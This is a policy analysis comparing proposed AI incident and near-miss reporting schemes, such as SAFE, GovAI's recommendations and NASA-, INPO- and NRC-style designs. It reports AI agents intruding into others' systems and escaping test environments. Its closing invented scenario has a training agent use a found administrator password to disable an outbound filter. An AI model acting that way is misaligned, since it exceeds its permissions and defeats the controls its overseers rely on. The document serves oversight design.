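Most people who propose a reporting scheme for AI cite NASA's aviation scheme, but they disagree about how much of it to copy. In 2023 Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, called for AI near-miss reporting that would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Existing catalogues of AI incidents relied on media reports, and journalists seldom hear of near misses. In *Message Incoming* (2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed a voluntary national hub at NIST, the US standards agency, and estimated that it would cost $10–25 million a year.

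Others want compulsion. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would make developers report to a government agency within 24 hours and let that agency order changes to their safety procedures. In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for the existing state and European rules:

- Make developers report near misses.
- Cover events during training, evaluation and internal use.
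- Have independent investigators examine the most serious events.
- Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
- Specify which data developers must keep.
- Encourage early and candid reports by testing a safe harbour.
- Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the fullest comparison with other industries, covering nine in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each scheme's purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the danger came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made.

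A scheme's purpose largely determines the rest of its design. A scheme can help people learn or hold them to account, but Wei and Heim found that few do both, because the two aims often require opposite rules. They suggest that a government with both aims may need two schemes. The United States already has two in aviation, with compulsory reports going to the NTSB and voluntary ones to NASA.

### SAFE, the industry's proposal

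The most detailed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Its sponsor, the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The alliance published a draft for comment on 4 August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting.

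Members would report an event if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft as saying that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer could not stay silent because its agent had believed it was in a simulation. Axios and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

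- **As soon as possible:** notify the organisations affected.
- **72 hours:** tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- **Four business days:** send SAFE a first, confidential report.
- **30 days:** publish a preliminary factual report, subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints".
- **90 days:** give an update on the fix.

SAFE does not seem to have started work. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed the draft as a current request for comments. The alliance had more than 100 members by October, including Microsoft, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. When a questioner suggested that members might not share information with rivals, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that success depended on the participants and pointed to how many there were (Tech.eu's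 *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026)). The absence of those four companies matters more than the number of members, because their models caused most of the publicly known incidents.

SAFE would still receive reports of some of those incidents from the organizations affected. Hugging Face helped to write the draft, so it could have reported the July intrusion even if OpenAI had not.

The four absent companies have their own agreement, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that gets out of a test environment might count as an exploitable flaw or a harmful capability, or as neither. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how, or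 how much, the companies use the agreement.

### Who may file a report

NASA takes reports from individuals and INPO takes them from companies. The NRC receives reports from both, since workers can contact it directly. An AI scheme could also accept reports from outside evaluators and from people or organisations that an agent has harmed.

A company has the logs and can explain what its agent did, so any scheme needs its reports. But the company also decides which events to report, and an employee may disagree. The NASA waiver would do little for such an employee, because an AI engineer, unlike a pilot, has no licence to lose for a mistake such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet. The engineer mainly has to fear the employer, as a nuclear worker does. Croxton and colleagues would therefore protect the hub's reporters from retaliation and let them reveal their names only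 to its staff.

In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists noted that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, so outside evaluators risked being banned or sued for looking for flaws. In March that year, more than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a safe harbour for independent evaluation. This would protect people who test other companies' models, which is much easier to justify than protecting developers from the consequences of their own models. Evaluators also need somewhere to report what they find. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a working demonstration of such a channel, FLARE-AI.

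An injured party sees the damage but rarely the cause, and may not know whose AI agent was involved, so GovAI wants better attribution. Even so, extra reporters add more than one might expect. Wei and Heim cite research on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, where one central system supplied most of the FAA's reports but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added detail to another 7 percent that others had already filed.

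Accepting all four kinds of reporter seems right, provided that one office matches up reports of the same event, as NASA's analysts do.

### Who receives it

The recipient could be a neutral public body (NASA's role), an association of companies (INPO's) or a regulator (the NRC's).

Croxton and colleagues chose NIST because it works closely with companies and has no power to punish them. SAFE would be closer to INPO. The Linux Foundation says that no single vendor or industry segment would control SAFE's findings, and that government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported an airspace violation to NASA. In *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, he objects that the draft contains no equivalent of NASA. He compares SAFE with the internet's address system, which the private sector began to coordinate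 in 1998 but which did not gain international legitimacy until 2016. SAFE's founders would have settled what counts as an incident by the end of a pilot phase, and latecomers would find that definition hard to change.

A neutral recipient is not enough to make companies take part. Only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined NASA's railway scheme, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models. They also point out that some aviation programmes rely on unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. Pilots fear their employer and the regulator most, and an ASAP committee without a union member would consist only of those two.

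Mandatory membership is more practical in AI than on the railways because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A government could require them to join a neutral scheme and still promise not to punish them for what they report to it. This would remove the easiest way to avoid reporting, which is to stay out of the scheme, though it would not make their reports candid.

Some evidence supports reporting to a regulator. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by Kesari that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent, possibly because companies became more careful. But a regulator may prefer not to collect reports that make it look bad.

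Having too many bodies receive reports would also be a mistake. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center shows one way to avoid this. It takes a single report of, say, a chemical spill or a railway accident and passes it to the agencies concerned.

### What protection, and for whom

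In AI, the party that needs protection is often the company, and the case for protecting a company is weaker than the case for protecting a pilot. "Safe harbour" can mean several kinds of protection, which differ greatly in how much everyone else has to give up.

| Protection for the company | What it would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | The regulator cannot use a report as evidence against the company that sent it | Customers and victims can still sue |
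| Reduced fines | The regulator imposes a smaller penalty if the company reported promptly | Companies may report only what they expect others to discover |
| Secrecy in court | Victims' lawyers cannot obtain the report | Victims may be unable to prove that the company knew of the danger |
| Immunity from lawsuits | Nobody can sue the company over the event | Victims bear the cost of the company's mistake |
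| Antitrust exemption | Competitors can discuss safety problems without fear of a cartel case | Companies might use the meetings to restrain competition |

SAFE offers none of these. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a short unsigned critique, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A plaintiff could therefore obtain the detailed records that members would keep for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But he was describing companies that had already shown interest, and the others probably have more to lose.

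Legal protection would probably bring in more reports, though nobody knows how many. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. But physicians may not do what they said they would, and their fears differ from a company's. ASAP also continued even after a ruling made an airline hand over its reports.

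*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends protecting developers from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This could mean only that reporting creates no new liability, or it could be read more broadly to excuse the event itself, which would let a company avoid a lawsuit by reporting what happened. The narrow reading is much easier to defend. IAPS also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A company that withheld reports would then lose money, but only if somebody could discover that it had withheld them.

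A reader commenting on Accascina's article pointed out that after the incidents of 2026, lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies anything like the immunity pilots get. The most they could easily defend is a ban on using a company's report as evidence against it. The regulator could still act on what it learned elsewhere, and victims would lose nothing. To qualify, a company should have to report promptly, notify anyone affected and keep its logs. The protection should lapse if the company had reported the same fault before and left it unfixed. GovAI's proposal for a trial scheme is sensible because a government can let a trial expire, whereas the FAA met fierce opposition when it tried to withdraw its waiver in 1979.

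Antitrust law may be the easiest obstacle to remove. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival company's model may need a lawyer's permission to call that company. The law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to give permission quickly, according to the legal website Just Security. Lawfare, another legal website, suggests that Congress copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

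### Which near misses count

In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent did major harm, so a scheme that only collects reports of harm would miss most of the evidence. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, sees the same problem in AI. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that breaches make the news, but nobody publishes cases where an agent probed a boundary and failed.

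There may be too many such cases. Uber monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day with a tool that reconstructs what each agent did, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). If an agent tried something it shouldn't in one session in 1,000 (an invented rate), Uber alone would have 200 near misses a day, or 73,000 a year. That is about two-thirds of the number of reports NASA receives each year from all of American aviation.

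Nuclear plants handle a similar problem by filtering in stages, so that only a small share of their condition reports reach INPO or the NRC. An AI developer could log everything, send the scheme monthly counts by type, and write individual reports only on events that meet a trigger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests exploring automated data collection, which suits AI better than aviation because the events are already in computer logs. However, the company would do the first filtering itself, and at Davis-Besse the plant's own staff classified serious problems as routine. Someone outside the company should check a random sample of the events it filters out.

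The proposals differ most over what should trigger a report. Ortega criticises definitions based on what "could plausibly" lead to harm, because a response team without the right expert on call may be unable to apply them. Under Ortega's scheme, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing from test results that the model cannot, for example, help an amateur attack a power grid. Any event that weakened a claim in it would be reportable. The developer would do much of the analysis before an emergency, but would also have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case in advance. The proposal does not specify how much an event must weaken a claim to be reportable, and it covers only models already in public use, which excludes the test escapes of 2026.

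A trigger like the NRC's, which requires a report when safety systems start up, might be simpler. A developer could report whenever an agent got past one barrier and only one other barrier stopped it. Counting the remaining barriers is cruder than the NRC's precursor calculations, but those calculations need failure rates, and nobody yet has reliable ones for the barriers around AI agents.

Companies will look for loopholes in any rule for when to report an incident. Kesari found that when some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, companies did not report these thefts even if the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw about 13 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

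### What records to keep, and who can see without a report

SAFE's members would preserve the prompts given to an agent, a trace of its steps, its use of tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that outsiders need such records because public accounts leave out sensitive material that may show why the agent acted, such as its written reasoning and browser history.

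Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's scheme, in which he said investigators can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder. He compared the recorder to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison is a good one, but recorder data goes to the airlines' own monitoring programmes, not to NASA's scheme. A federal regulation largely protects airlines from penalties in those programmes. SAFE would use similar data without that protection.

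That omission could lead to worse records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately document less. GovAI proposes specifying what developers must preserve, much as the NTSB does for aircraft operators. The full record can stay with the company until an investigator asks for it, which also avoids collecting many companies' passwords and private data in one place.

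Aviation has another advantage, which the reader who commented on Accascina's article pointed out. Controllers can see on radar that an aircraft is in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, but no outsider can watch what happens inside an AI laboratory. A company that doubts it will be found out has little reason to report. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. It would, but the objection stands because the system would contain only what people chose to report.

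AI has some partial substitutes for radar. Victims notice intrusions, evaluators stationed inside a company can read its logs, and cloud providers see the traffic that leaves their machines. According to the same reader, a cloud firewall detected an agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training. The team first assumed it was an ordinary security problem, and identified its own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps to the training records. None of these observers sees everything, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to monitor its traffic. Random inspections of the logs would come closest to radar, but they need the company's consent or a law.

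### Who investigates

NASA does not investigate, the NTSB investigates but cannot give orders, and the NRC can do both. SAFE would look for failures that recur across its members and recommend controls. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and CSET has proposed a permanent independent agency for significant incidents.

Ortega would give the agency the most power. It could demand documents and access to the model, including some of its internal workings, and could then require every relevant developer to adopt its recommendations. The Potomac collision supports giving somebody the power to require changes, since the FAA's own controllers had identified the danger and nobody made the FAA act. But an agency that gives orders may later have to investigate its own orders. Wei and Heim say companies are more willing to join the NTSB's investigations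 because it has no regulatory power. The NTSB could also criticise the FAA over the Potomac collision because it was not part of the FAA.

A workable scheme would divide the work between an investigator that cannot punish and a regulator that must answer each of the investigator's recommendations in writing by a deadline. The regulator would then be responsible for GovAI's last recommendation, that developers plan fixes and somebody checks them.

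Fixes may also be harder to define than in a nuclear plant. An engineer can replace a faulty seal, but Krell notes that when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, there is often no patch to issue. Retraining may reduce the behaviour without ending it. Many of the most reliable fixes will therefore be made outside the model, such as removing a stray password or blocking a connection.

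### When the lessons become public

Under SAFE's draft, companies would publish a preliminary report within 30 days when appropriate. Accascina asks who decides what is appropriate, and proposes a default of "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not alone decide whether publication was safe.

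NASA follows roughly this rule, but each pilot it protects is one of a very large number. If only four companies could have trained the model in a report, a reader has a one in four chance of guessing the right one before reading the details. Mentioning the month, the task or the size of the model may be enough to identify the company, and removing enough detail to prevent this might leave nothing useful.

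One way to make the company behind a report harder to identify is to collect reports from more companies. SAFE would take reports from companies that deploy agents as well as those that build them, so many of its reports could come from any of a hundred organisations. Another is to publish lessons in batches some months later, describing the failed control and not the model. INPO avoids the problem by sharing its reports only within a closed group. The remaining option is to name the company, as the NRC does when it publishes Licensee Event Reports. For compulsory reports on serious near misses, it seems better to name the developer and protect only individual employees, because competitors will recognise the developer anyway.

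Publication may also help attackers. Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which people need to share to learn from them, from security weaknesses, which are risky to share. An agent's escape is often both. Software companies usually tell whoever can fix a flaw before they publish it. This works less well for AI models, because a weakness in a model's behaviour may have no complete fix, so publication could be delayed indefinitely. A scheme could publish the defence without the method of attack, and set a date on which somebody independent must review anything it withholds. Without such a date, secrecy can last much longer than necessary, as it did with the NRC's fire-protection documents.

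Croxton and colleagues propose giving earlier or fuller access to other people's reports to contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their own. This discourages companies from learning from others' reports without sharing theirs. But a small developer with no incidents to report would get its warnings last, so urgent warnings should go to everyone.

### One blocked connection under three schemes

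Suppose a company is training an agent to repair software inside a sealed environment. One night the internal server that supplies software packages fails. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old settings file, uses it to switch off the filter on outgoing requests, and tries to download the package it needs from a public website. A firewall blocks the connection and sends an alert that an engineer reads in the morning. Nothing has left the company's network, but technicians had planned to take the firewall down for maintenance the following night, and the old settings file came with a training tool that other developers also use.

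This invented event is a near miss by the definition used for aircraft and reactors. California's law would not require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer. Ortega's scheme would not cover it, because the model is not in public use. GovAI's recommendations would cover near misses during training, and SAFE might count this event among its "certain near misses".

The table assumes that each older scheme applies to AI with its usual deadlines, and that somebody files.

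| Scheme | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS-like | The company knows. The neutral body may have the engineer's report but has probably not read it. | Analysts have questioned the engineer and returned the name strip. If they saw a wider hazard, they have alerted the tool's maker and other developers. | Anyone may be able to read a de-identified account, if the analysts selected it. Nobody can question the engineer again or knows for certain whether developers fixed the problem. |
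| INPO-like | The company knows. | The company has filed at least a first record, which other members can read. The association may have issued a recommendation. | Members have had to act on any high-level recommendation, and visiting teams have checked about half of them. The public knows nothing. |
| NRC-like | The regulator knows from a telephone call. The public can read a short notice on the next working day. | The regulator's inspectors have asked questions, but the full report is not due until day 60. | Anyone can read the company's report, with its name and the cause but without security details. The regulator has judged how serious the event was. |

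Each row depends on a different party deciding to report. In the ASRS-like scheme, the engineer must choose to write a report. The promised protection may not encourage this much, because the engineer's most likely worry is that a manager would recognise the story. In the INPO-like scheme, the company must consider the event important enough to send, and it may decide that it isn't because the firewall worked.

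Under the NRC-like scheme, whether the company must report depends on how the rule classifies the firewall. If it counts as a safety system that activated, the company must telephone the regulator within eight hours. If it counts as a working duplicate of the failed filter, the exception for single failures might apply, and the regulator would not hear about the failure. The NRC's rules contain both provisions, so whoever adapts them to AI will have to decide which one applies to a firewall.

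Suppose a second developer uses the same training tool and has the same password in its settings file. Under the NRC-like scheme, it could read the public notice within a day or two, but a short notice might not mention the tool, and nobody would require the developer to look. The ASRS-like scheme could warn it within weeks if an analyst realised that the file came with the tool, but the developer could ignore the warning. The INPO-like scheme might take about as long and would inform only members, but a high-level recommendation would require them to remove the password, and a visiting team would eventually check that they had.
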